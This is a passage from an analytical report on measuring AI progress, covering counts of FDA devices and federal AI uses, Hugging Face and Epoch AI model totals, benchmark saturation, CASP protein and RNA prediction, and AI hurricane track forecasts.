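| Revised total, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Revised total, without NASA or the Department of Energy | about 2,036 | 2,846 | about 40% |

The Department of Energy is a less certain case. Its list grew by 330% in 2025, to 340 uses, after growing in 2023 and shrinking in 2024. The department attributed both earlier changes to clarifications of what counts as research, and NASA gave GAO the same explanation for the drop in its own list in 2024. Some of Energy's increase in 2025 may be real, so 51% is a better central estimate than 40%.

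Changes in coverage distort the growth from 2023 to 2024 even more. Brookings counted 21 agencies with AI uses to report in 2023. The total that year was roughly 720 uses, about a fifth of the 2025 figure. By 2024 the total had almost tripled, but the number of reporting agencies had nearly doubled. At the 11 agencies GAO followed through both years, uses rose 94%, from 571 to 1,110.

In the raw counts, growth fell from nearly 200% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. It fell from 94% to 51% when the comparison starts from GAO's 11 agencies and leaves NASA out of the 2025 figure. The second comparison is fairer but still rough. GAO chose agencies that had reported using generative AI, which creates text, images or other content, so they were probably growing faster than the rest. The drops at NASA and Energy bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Growth probably slowed, but one change between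 two growth rates is weak evidence of a trend.

Generative uses made up about 6% of the uses in GAO's figures at the start but accounted for nearly half of the overall growth. They rose from 32 to 282, while all other uses rose from 539 to 828, an increase of 54%. The other uses are the closer match to traditional task-specific systems, though not an exact one, since at least one generative project also has a bounded job, extracting reports of polio outbreaks from publications. Of the 282 generative uses, 84 had got no further than a documented need, and another 75 were still being purchased or developed.

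These percentages also don't show how many systems were new each year, because they describe the whole list, and most uses stay on it until an agency retires or drops them. The net increase was about 1,400 uses in 2024 and 1,478 in 2025, or 1,071 in 2025 without NASA, so the yearly increase barely grew and may have shrunk. The number of new uses must be higher, since some entries disappeared. Brookings matched just over 1,000 entries between the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name, which leaves up to about 2,600 that might be new. Some of those are surely old uses under new names, because not every agency gives its entries a permanent identifier.

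GAO found duplicates and empty fields in the inventories, and had earlier told 15 agencies to correct theirs. It still judged the data good enough for a general overview. The data can support the claim that reported uses rose by roughly half in 2025, but not claims that depend on a difference of a few percentage points.

### Quality, missing systems and review capacity

An FDA authorisation allows a company to sell a device but doesn't show that hospitals have bought it. In the federal inventory, half of the 2025 entries (1,818) were in operation or on trial, and about 9% of the total had been retired. Both registers are still closer to real use than a list of research papers would be, because each FDA device has at least gone through review and each federal use has a purpose.

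Neither count can show whether systems are getting better. A device can get 510(k) clearance without improving on earlier devices, and the public evidence is often too sparse to check whether it does. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices authorised up to 2023 and found details of a study for only 368 of them. Six of those studies were randomised trials. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* found prospective testing, which follows new cases instead of using stored ones, for 33 of the 717 radiology devices with submission documents.

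General-purpose models barely appear in the FDA's figures. As of September 2026, according to Mesko, the FDA had authorised no device that used generative AI. Growth of about 27% a year has therefore come from more conventional systems. Chatbots have not yet visibly replaced these systems, though the FDA's list excludes doctors' use of ordinary chatbots.

The FDA's capacity to review devices can also limit the count. If better tools halved the time needed to build a scan reader, companies could submit more of them, but without more reviewers the queue might grow instead of the number of authorisations. Innolitics saw no sign of this in 2025, when reviews seemed slightly faster than the year before. It found the fewest clearances in October (21) and November (19), around the time of a 43-day government shutdown. The shutdown may have delayed decisions, or the records for those months may have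 been incomplete when Innolitics searched them.

A change in the law could alter the series far more. In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review). The FDA's log of announcements, *CDRH New* (2026), has since listed a Federal Register notice of 16 September on exemptions for radiology software that detects, diagnoses or triages. Exempt products would no longer need the clearance documents that the FDA searches to compile its list, so future counts could omit them even if companies kept releasing them at the same pace. Triage software alone accounts for 86 entries so far.

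## Counts from model repositories and research databases

Developers can upload models to Hugging Face without approval, so its totals include many task-specific systems that never come before a regulator or a federal agency. They also include abandoned experiments and thousands of copies of the same popular models. Epoch AI keeps a far smaller database of models chosen by its staff. Neither count shows how many useful systems appear each year, because Hugging Face's includes too much else and Epoch's leaves most of them out.

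### What Hugging Face counts

The platform stores each model in a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change. According to *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023), uploaders can add a README file describing the model, known as a model card, and tags for details such as its task, but many don't. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of the models they studied, and *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (2023) found that almost 30% had no tags at all, which made it impossible to sort them by task. The platform's total includes every public model repository, whatever it contains. Three of the ten most downloaded repositories in *Economies of Open Intelligence* are called "fav_models", "misc" and "dependencies", which sound more like bundles of files than single models.

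Most uploads are probably derivatives of existing models, because these are much cheaper to make than new ones. Training a capable language model from scratch can cost millions of dollars, whereas fine-tuning a small one may take an afternoon on a single chip, and converting a model to another file format takes no training. People also upload many versions of a popular model to suit computers with different memory and software. On 28 October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed thirty trending models. One was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and three more were altered copies of it from other uploaders. The list also had a few models for clearly limited tasks, such as translation, forecasting time series and outlining objects in images.

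### Totals since 2023

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports over 300,000 model repositories on Hugging Face in August 2023, and *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) found 555,755 on 18 March 2024. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counted 1.88 million in August 2025, close to the 1.86 million that Laufer and colleagues collected at about the same time. Hugging Face's mid-year report for 2026 gives 2.43 million at the start of the year and 2.96 million at the end of July, according to a Chinese news account, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The platform's counter had reached 3,192,960 by 28 October.

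| Date | Public models | Added per day since the previous date | Growth of the total, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | over 300,000 | | |
| 18 March 2024 | 555,755 | about 1,200 | about 180% |
| August 2025 | 1.88 million | about 2,600 | about 140% |
| Start of 2026 | 2.43 million | about 4,000 | about 95% |
| End of July 2026 | 2.96 million | about 2,500 | 41% |
| 28 October 2026 | 3.19 million | about 2,600 | 36% |

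The calculations date both August figures to mid-month. The additions are net because the total excludes models that their owners have deleted or made private.

The growth rate of the total fell at every step, but additions per day are more informative than a running total. They roughly doubled between the first two periods, rose again in late 2025 and then fell back. The late-2025 peak may be partly an artefact of comparing totals from two sources that may have counted slightly differently. Leaving out the figure for the start of 2026 gives an average of about 3,000 additions a day from August 2025 to October 2026. That is 16% more than in the previous period, or growth of about 12% a year, whereas the pace had earlier doubled in about a year. Yearly additions were probably still rising a little over this longer period, but their growth had slowed sharply.

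AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025) described growth that was still speeding up. The first million models took more than 1,000 days, counting from March 2022, and the second million took 335. Hugging Face also gained more models from January to 27 August 2025 than in all of 2024, so the average pace was at least 50% faster. The pace did rise, but the shorter time per million is weaker evidence than it looks, because steady percentage growth also makes each million arrive sooner than the last. A total that doubles every 335 days, for example, goes from two million to three million in 196 days. At the average pace of 2026, another million takes about 390 days, longer than the second million took.

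Hugging Face gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's autumn report. That count includes datasets and Spaces, which are applications that run on the site. The number of models rose by only about 760,000 over roughly the same months.

### Originals, fine-tunes and compressed copies

It is hard to divide all these models into new base models, fine-tunes and compressed copies, because the information about which model was made from which comes from tags. If the maker of a fine-tune leaves out the tag that names its parent model, the fine-tune looks like a new base model.

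The mid-year report counts derivatives of the largest model families. Constellation Research quotes it as giving 151,448 for Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 for Google's models. It puts Qwen's total at 2.6 times Meta's, which implies about 58,000 for Meta. Together, these derivatives make up only about a tenth of all models on the platform. Other base models have derivatives too (in Laufer and colleagues' data, the image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most direct descendants), but the view that most models are derivatives still rests more on their low cost and on missing tags than on a full count.

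Many of the models derived from Qwen are compressed copies. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that users had made 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, usually in compressed form. That is about 19% of Qwen's derivatives. Qwen's own developers had published only 54 of the GGUF versions. The compressed share is probably higher than 19%, because the remaining derivatives include copies compressed in other formats, along with fine-tunes, merges of several models, and adapters (small files that modify a model without replacing it).

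Compressed copies of models seem to be multiplying faster than models overall. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of repositories that declare the GGUF library, which is often used for compressed models, rose by 464%. The number using Transformers, a standard library for building and running models, rose by 16%, and the platform's total rose by 22%. Some of the GGUF increase could come from people relabelling existing models. But if even half of it is new uploads, a growing part of the yearly count consists of old models in a new format.

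The number of models counted in a family can double depending on the definition. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* contrasts Hugging Face's July count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives with Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000. Hugging Face (2026) itself gave two counts in March, more than 113,000 derivatives and over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Comparing the tagged total for March with the narrower count for July would make the family appear to have shrunk by about a quarter.

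### Qwen's steady output

People added Qwen derivatives at a steady rate of about 180 to 210 a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, so production did not accelerate. At that rate, they add as many repositories in a little over eight days as there are entries on the FDA's list of AI devices.

The running total's percentage growth slowed. Counting back from 151,448 at the midpoint rate of 195 a day gives about 110,000 derivatives at the start of the year. On that estimate, the total grew by 5.5% in January and 4.2% in July. By the autumn report it had passed 170,000, which is consistent with roughly the same daily output since July.

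The theory of shared base models suggests that a better base model sets off a burst of adaptations, which should appear as a jump in these figures. The mid-year report instead attributes the steady flow to developers' habit of using Qwen by default. A range for seven months could hide a short burst after a release, and one family could gain derivatives that would otherwise have been built on another. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families they studied followed S-shaped curves, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. The platform's overall growth therefore depends on new families growing as older ones level off.

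### Science and robotics models

The platform's total can hide rapid growth in specialised fields. According to 凤凰网's summary, users released about 14,800 models for scientific research between 1 January and 20 November 2026, up 139% from about 6,200 in the same period of 2025. Additions to the platform as a whole were flat or falling during that time. Scientific models made up only about 2% of the year's additions, so their growth barely affected the total.

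This is the best evidence from Hugging Face that the number of task-specific systems is growing quickly, but it gives only one growth rate. The report excluded bulk uploads by a few accounts from its scientific dataset figures, but apparently not from its model figures. A single user who uploaded a thousand variants of one protein model could therefore account for more than a tenth of the increase.

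Robotics also rose from 40th among about 50 categories of model in 2022 to second in 2026, behind text generation. The number of repositories using LeRobot, Hugging Face's software library for robotics, grew by 194% in the first seven months of 2026. Many robotics models are task-specific because they control one type of machine doing a few tasks. But a free library makes uploading easier, so part of the rise may come from people sharing models they would otherwise have kept private.

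AI agents now do some of the uploading. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds. This figure doesn't measure how much of the development work agents do, because an agent may have trained the model it uploaded or only uploaded it for its owner.

### How many models people use

Few of the platform's models attract many users. In the mid-year report, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Of the 2.96 million models, then, about 44,000 received nearly all the downloads, and only about 426,000 had reached 200.

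Part of this concentration comes from age. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026. Automatic downloads add to the older models' lead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes how tests of vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly download one small, old model. To limit this effect, the study counted at most one download per user per day, and for some analyses only downloads within a year of a model's release.

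Downloads can also understate use. A hospital could download a scan-reading model once and run it every day for years, so a threshold of 200 downloads would exclude some systems that matter greatly to a few users. Popular models can be task-specific too. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data only detects explicit images.

Counts based on the 200-download threshold are also inconsistent over time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 851,000 models, or 45% of the total, had at least 200 downloads in August 2025. In March 2026, Hugging Face said that about half of its models had fewer than 200. The mid-year report implies that only 426,000 had reached 200. A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, and owners are unlikely to have deleted hundreds of thousands of fairly popular models, so the sources must have counted downloads differently. The apparent drop in the number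 of used models almost certainly didn't happen.

### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI avoids most of the copies by choosing what to include. Its database covers more than 3,500 models from 1950 onwards, which Epoch AI gathers from literature reviews, conference proceedings, highly cited papers and outside suggestions, along with a weekly automated search for new releases. It flags a model as notable if it meets any of these criteria:

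- It improved on the best existing result on a recognised benchmark.
- Its paper received more than 1,000 citations.
- It had more than a million monthly users.
- It cost more than $1 million to develop.
- It was historically important.

The full database also includes models that meet none of these criteria. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains that Epoch added some of them because its researchers found them while studying other topics, such as AI for biology. The number of biology models therefore depends partly on when Epoch decided to study the subject.

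*70 Years of AI*, an independent analysis by Zoya Malik, used 3,305 models from the database. It counted 521 released in 2023 and 944 in 2024, an increase of 81%. Language models made up 47% of the whole collection, biology models 12% and vision models 11%. Biology, which includes models that predict protein structure, is the most clearly task-specific of these domains, though many vision models also have one bounded job.

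Biology accounts for 12 per cent of the 3,305 models, or about 400 across all years. The database's yearly count rose by 423 between 2023 and 2024 alone, so biology can't explain the whole rise and probably explains a small part. The boundaries between domains are rough because Malik assigned each model to one main domain, even when Epoch had listed several.

Changes in Epoch's own work could have produced much of the 81%. Suppose developers released 1,000 eligible models in each of two years, and Epoch found 500 of the first year's by hand and 900 of the second year's with a better search. Its count would rise by 80% with no change in the pace of development. Malik found that a model's year of publication was the best predictor of whether Epoch had flagged it as notable, and attributed this mainly to the expansion of the database.

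Late entries distort the counts for the most recent years in the opposite direction. Epoch aims to add major models within two weeks, but it adds others during periodic literature reviews. A model that predicts how enzymes behave is more likely to be added late than a new chatbot from a large company. The notability criteria add to the delay, since a chatbot can reach a million users within weeks, while a scientific paper usually takes years to collect 1,000 citations. The latest figures therefore probably miss more task-specific systems than general ones.

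Archived copies of the database would help correct for the delays. An analyst could compare the 2023 models that Epoch had recorded by the end of 2024 with the 2024 models it had recorded by the end of 2025, giving both years the same time for late entries. But this would not correct for any improvement in Epoch's search between those dates.

### Papers and patents

Counts of papers are a weaker indicator, because a paper may not lead to a working system and several papers can describe the same one. Such counts also include the many papers that test or adapt existing models rather than introduce new systems. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, outnumbered those that used only closed models by three to one.

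Patent counts are an even less direct measure of finished products. An inventor can patent a method without building a product, and a company may file dozens of patents for one system, or none if it keeps its methods secret. Most applications stay unpublished for 18 months, so counts for the latest years are too low at first.

### Counting distinct systems in use

A better rule would allow one entry for each new bounded job and exclude later versions and copies. A model would qualify only if enough separate users downloaded it within a year of its release, and analysts would wait until every model had been out for a full year before counting. Systems with few but important users would need another test, such as evidence that a hospital or laboratory runs them.

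Nobody can apply the whole rule to the published totals, but applying parts of it lowers the counts. Leaving out GGUF conversions reduces the number of Qwen derivatives from 151,448 to about 123,000, before removing other duplicates. Requiring 200 lifetime downloads cuts the platform's total from 2.96 million to about 426,000, and keeping only the repositories that receive nearly all the downloads leaves about 44,000. All of these figures still include general-purpose models. Experts select far fewer models. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models that its editors consider important, had 817 entries in September 2026.

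The rule would also change the trend, probably reducing growth in 2026 more than in earlier years because GGUF repositories multiplied so quickly. Counts of scientific and robotics models would fall less if those models really do new tasks. The figure for 2026 would not be complete until the end of 2027, when models released in December 2026 would have been available for a year.

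## How fast performance on single tasks improves

Researchers measure improvement on a single task separately from the number of new systems, using the best score to date on a fixed benchmark.

To track the best performance on a task, researchers collect every published result, sort the results by date and keep only those that beat all earlier ones. If systems score 70%, 74%, 72% and 79% in four successive years, the record is 70%, 74%, 74% and 79%. The record can never fall, but it can rise by luck. If twenty teams enter equally good systems, the highest score will usually be above what any of those systems would average on new questions. More entrants can therefore produce new records without better methods.

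The number of questions in a benchmark limits how small an improvement it can detect. A system that gets 95% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If the scores of two such systems vary independently, they have to differ by about two points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A year's progress can be smaller than that when scores are already close to 100%.

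### How the scale changes the trend

Suppose the best accuracy on a test goes from 90% to 95% to 97.5% over two years.

| Scale | First year | Second year | Third year | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | Gains of 5 and 2.5 points: slowing |
| Error rate | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | Halves each year: steady |
| Avoidable errors, if the answer key is wrong for 2% of questions | 8% | 3% | 0.5% | Falls by 63%, then 83%: accelerating |

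In the last row, a perfect system would score only 98%, so the analyst subtracts two points from each error rate. Correcting for any ceiling below 100% turns the steady halving into an acceleration, and analysts seldom know exactly where the ceiling is. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 6.5% of the answer key is wrong for MMLU, a widely used exam for language models.

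The best scale depends on what people use the system for. A clinic that corrects every mistake by hand saves 50 corrections per thousand scans when the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but only 25 when it halves again, so for the clinic progress has slowed. Progress looks steady for a job with 20 steps that fails if any step goes wrong. If errors at each step are independent, the same two reductions in the error rate raise the chance of finishing the job from 12% to 36% and then to 60%, a gain of about 24 percentage points each time. An analyst who picks the scale after seeing the scores can therefore choose which trend to report.

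### Benchmark records up to 2022

The widest survey of such records is now mostly of historical interest, because its data end in mid-2022. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used results from Papers With Code, then the largest collection of its kind, and covered 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks in computer vision and language. Nearly half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, which is too few to show a trend.

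The analysis of the shape of progress covered only records with at least five entries over at least a year. That left 1,079 records from 654 benchmarks, as a benchmark with several scoring rules has several records. A self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar curves, revealed three clusters.

| Shape of the record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
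| Early gains, then little or no improvement | 378 | 35% |
| Little improvement, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The second cluster combines saturation with stagnation because their curves look alike. A record can stop improving when systems reach the benchmark's ceiling, when researchers run out of ideas, or when they lose interest and stop submitting results. The 35% share probably understates how often progress stops, since the analysis excluded tasks with fewer than five entries.

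If about a fifth of tasks go through a burst, a few will be in one at almost any time, so anyone looking for examples of rapid acceleration will find them.

Ott and colleagues also examined when the gains came, by dividing the gain from each new record by the total gain over the benchmark's whole history. In the invented example above, the total is 7.5 points, so the second year accounts for 67% of it and the third for 33%. By this measure, large improvements in language tasks clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, while vision tasks followed no common pattern. The method can't show whether one task improved faster than another, because every benchmark's gains add up to 100%.

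### Saturation in current benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 text benchmarks for language models and tries to distinguish saturation from stagnation. It defines a benchmark as stagnant if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling.

In practice they had no independent measure of the ceiling, so they used the best score to date. Their index therefore depends only on how tightly the top five models bunch together:

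*S* = exp(−*R*²)

Here *R* is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small enough to be noise. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation.

That number is sensitive to how Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the top model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. If the test is treated as having 100 questions, the gap has a standard error of about four points and the index is 0.78, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points, the gap is clearly real, and the index is practically zero. When they reran their analysis with full test sizes, only 18% of the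 benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed, so it is more reliable than the total of 29.

Saturation affected 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, though the age trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private seemed to make no difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Larger tests and those written by experts were less prone to saturation.

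The study covers a single point in time, so the 43% is not evidence that benchmarks now become saturated faster than they used to. Comparing speeds would require knowing the age at which each benchmark became saturated, including those from 2015 or 2018 that researchers have since abandoned.

Scores can also stay flat because a test is faulty. OpenAI found that some of the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rejected correct solutions. Fixing such checks could make scores rise sharply even if the models stayed the same.

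### Time to human level

A popular chart compares AI scores with human scores on a series of tests. AI passes the human score on newer tests much sooner after their release, and people often take this as proof that progress is accelerating.

Margondai and colleagues find that where AI has passed experts on a test, it has repeatedly taken one to two years to get from well below their level to at or above it. They cite GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the test appeared in late 2023, experts with PhDs scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, a model scored 88%.

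Systems did make these crossings quickly, but the chart can't show that crossings have become faster, partly because test designers choose how hard to make a test for current systems. If systems gain ten points every year, a test that starts 50 points below the human score takes five years to cross, and one that starts 20 points below takes two. GPQA started 26 points below. The chart also counts time from a test's release, even if researchers had already been working on the underlying ability for years.

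The chart would slope the same way even if the pace had not changed, because a test from 2024 appears on a 2026 chart only if it was crossed within two years. Suppose that half of each year's new tests take one year to cross and the other half take ten. On a chart drawn in 2026, tests from 2010 would average 5.5 years. Tests from 2020 would average one year, because the slow half would not have been crossed yet and so would not appear.

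The human score is often uncertain. GPQA's experts would have scored 74% without the errors they later recognised. In another comparison, an AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists who could not use search engines or consult colleagues. With those aids, they might have scored high enough that AI would have passed them much later.

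A better comparison would use tests with the same starting gap and include those that AI has not yet passed. Researchers can also track a single task and check whether each halving of the error takes less time than the last. Another option is to use composite indices.

### Protein structures since 1994

Few tasks have a long enough record to show how fast performance improves. One is predicting a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has given research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants can't have seen the answers or trained their models on them. The usual score, GDT, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close enough to their true positions.

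Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* gives the top overall scores for the early rounds, and AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives those for 2020. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), a review by the organisers, is the best guide to the two latest completed rounds.

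| Round | All targets | Hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | |
| 2002 | About 60 | |
| 2004–2014 | Around 60 | |
| 2016 | Around 60 | 52.9 |
| 2018 | More than 10% above the previous best | 65.7 |
| 2020 | 92.4 | 87.0 |
| 2022 | Slightly higher | |
| 2024 | Almost unchanged | |

The table combines several measures. Up to 2020, the scores for all targets are the winner's median, while the last two entries describe the best prediction from any group. For the hardest targets, the 2016 and 2018 figures are averages of the best models submitted, and the 2020 figure is the median for AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system. The proteins also change each round, so small differences mean little.

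The main changes are far too large for that to matter. The top score rose by about 1.6 points a year from 1994 to 2002, hardly moved for the next 14 years, and then rose by about eight points a year from 2016 to 2020. On the hardest targets, progress accelerated both in points, from a gain of 13 in 2018 to 21 in 2020, and as a share of the distance left to a perfect 100, from 27% to 62%.

DeepMind accounted for only part of the 2018 jump. The essay *AlphaFold @ CASP13* estimated that the second-best entrant had improved by about as much as the field usually did between rounds, and that the first AlphaFold added the same amount again. The essay cautions that this estimate rests on only a few earlier rounds and on targets of varying difficulty.

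Progress on some parts of the task had already begun to speed up. When a laboratory has solved the structure of a related protein, predictors can use it as a template. CASP's organisers report that accuracy on such targets improved twice as much from 2014 to 2018 as from 2004 to 2014, which makes the yearly pace about five times as fast. Predictors also got better at the intermediate step of working out which parts of the chain touch each other. The best group's precision at this rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. It did not increase noticeably in 2020, even though the finished structures improved more that year than in any other round of the contest.

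The plateau since 2020 looks like saturation. Laboratory measurements contain errors, so even a perfect prediction would be unlikely to score 100. About two thirds of the targets in 2020 already scored above 90. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most predictions now agree with experiments about as closely as the experiments allow. In 2024, the predictions helped one assessor suggest corrections to three experimental structures. Methods kept improving on the worst cases, but those gains barely change the median score.

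Predictions of how several proteins fit together, a related task, improved sharply one round later. In 2022 the accuracy of the predicted contacts between proteins almost doubled, as groups extended AlphaFold's methods to these complexes. The gain in 2024 was smaller, and some of it may have come from easier targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. A single advance can therefore lead to rapid gains on several tasks at different times, and counting each as a separate discovery would exaggerate how often breakthroughs happen.

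Scores from CASP's 2026 round will be hard to compare with those from earlier rounds. In their call for targets, the organisers asked for structures that AlphaFold 3 struggles with and suggested that any it predicts well are probably too easy, so average scores could fall even if every method has improved.

### RNA, where deep learning stalled

In 2022, CASP began testing predictions of the structure of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. Researchers hoped that the methods behind the protein results would also work for RNA. In the 2024 round, which had 42 targets, Kryshtafovych and colleagues saw no apparent improvement on the previous round. The best deep-learning entries were no better than traditional methods, and almost all predictions were poor when no related structure was available as a template.

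The predictions got most of the standard pairs between RNA's building blocks right but did very badly on the unusual pairs that also shape the molecule. In one typical case, the closest prediction missed all six unusual pairs found in the laboratory and added one that wasn't there.

These scores have stagnated far below the maximum. CASP's organisers say new deep-learning methods for RNA are appearing at a fast pace, so lack of interest doesn't explain the stagnation. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely cause is a shortage of data, because laboratories have solved far fewer RNA structures than protein structures for models to learn from. If they are right, more laboratory work would help more than faster programming or cheaper training.

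Two rounds are a short record. Overall scores for proteins were flat for 14 years before they improved rapidly, and an observer in 2014 would have had little reason to expect that improvement.

### Hurricane tracks

Hurricane forecasting has a longer and more detailed record than protein prediction, and its accuracy shows no sign of reaching a limit. Every six hours while a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts where the storm's centre will be up to five days later. After the season, the Center measures how far each forecast was from the storm's actual position, in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

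*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors in official Atlantic forecasts one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades. Errors four and five days ahead have fallen by 60% to 70% in 20 years, or roughly 4.5% to 6% a year. In the eastern Pacific, errors one to three days ahead are 60% to 70% lower than in 1990, but the five-year average had levelled off before 2025.

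Storms are harder to forecast in some seasons, so the Center also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than a simple statistical model's. Skill can improve even when errors grow. In 2025 the average error in three-day forecasts of Atlantic wind strength was 15.8 knots, 45% above the average for the previous five years. But the simple model's error rose by 65%, because many storms strengthened unusually fast, so skill improved from 43% to 50%.

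Forecasters at the Center first used AI models in live operations in 2025, and Google DeepMind's was the best of them. The figures below compare its average track errors that year with the official ones for the same sets of forecasts.

| Days ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Difference | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
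| 1 | 31.1 | 26.4 | −15% | 27.3 | 27.5 | +1% |
| 2 | 49.2 | 41.4 | −16% | 41.1 | 38.7 | −6% |
| 3 | 81.4 | 66.5 | −18% | 52.6 | 45.3 | −14% |
| 4 | 113.9 | 111.7 | −2% | 77.8 | 56.7 | −27% |
| 5 | 168.5 | 173.1 | +3% | 111.9 | 87.3 | −22% |

The model did best at short range in the Atlantic and at long range in the Pacific, but this difference may be due to small samples. The five-day figures come from 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, and many of those are repeated forecasts of the same few storms, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

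If Atlantic errors fell by 75% over 20 years, they fell by about 6.7% a year, so an 18% improvement is about three years' progress in one step. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) claims a much larger improvement, equal to about a decade of progress, in which the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

Both estimates can be right because they use different baselines. DeepMind compared its system with other models, such as the European weather centre's. The Center's 2025 figures for the Atlantic support its estimate. DeepMind's average error three days ahead was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the European model's 65.2 two days ahead. Official forecasts are harder to beat because forecasters combine many models with their own judgement. In 2025 they could also consult DeepMind's predictions, so the official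 figures already include part of its benefit.

AI may have helped end the plateau in the accuracy of official forecasts for the eastern Pacific. Their average error three days ahead was 32% lower in 2025 than in the previous five years, and the Center set accuracy records at every range from one to five days. The storms were somewhat easier to forecast than usual, but the official error still fell by about 23% as a share of the simple model's error. This is only one season, and the Center has not separated the effect of AI from that of other changes.

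The model's lead continued in 2026. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than those of the official forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. In 2025, its five-day advantage was only 6% when the two areas in the table are pooled. The model may well have improved, since DeepMind updated it and increased the number of scenarios it runs for each storm from 50 to 1,000. But the two years are hard to compare, because the 2026 figures cover only part of a season, include another stretch of ocean and come from different storms.

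Meszaros (2026) notes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that new forecasting models usually take years to refine after their introduction, but this model was among the best by the end of its first Atlantic season.

AI has improved forecasts of a storm's strength much less than forecasts of its path. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), intensity forecasting has often stagnated over the past 30 years, with slow progress in the last 15. In 2025, DeepMind's intensity errors were about the same as those of the official forecasts in the Atlantic and larger in the eastern Pacific, and in 2026 its model was again only keeping pace. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the European centre's own AI system is substantially better than its physics-based model at predicting where storms go, but tends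 to underestimate how strong they are.

The evidence so far suggests that errors in storm-track forecasts had a large one-off drop. Progress was faster during the two years in which this happened, but a lasting acceleration would require errors to keep falling from the new, lower level by more than their old yearly rate. Checking this will take several more seasons of data from the National Hurricane Center, which publishes the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970.

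## How fast the cost of reaching a fixed result falls

Researchers also measure progress by holding the result fixed and tracking the computation, time or money needed to reach it. If training a scan reader to 95% accuracy takes 1,000 hours of chip time one year, 250 the next and 100 the year after, the time needed falls by a factor of 4 and then by a factor of 2.5. It therefore halves every six months at first and then about every nine, so progress has slowed.

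This measure avoids saturation, because costs can keep falling after the best scores have stopped rising. But it misses abilities that no earlier system had. Nobody knows whether the protein-prediction methods of 2018 could have matched AlphaFold 2 on the hardest targets, or how much computation they would have needed. The cost of that result can therefore be tracked only from 2020, after the most important advance. The usual figures also leave out the cost of research, and cover only the final training run or the price of using a finished model.

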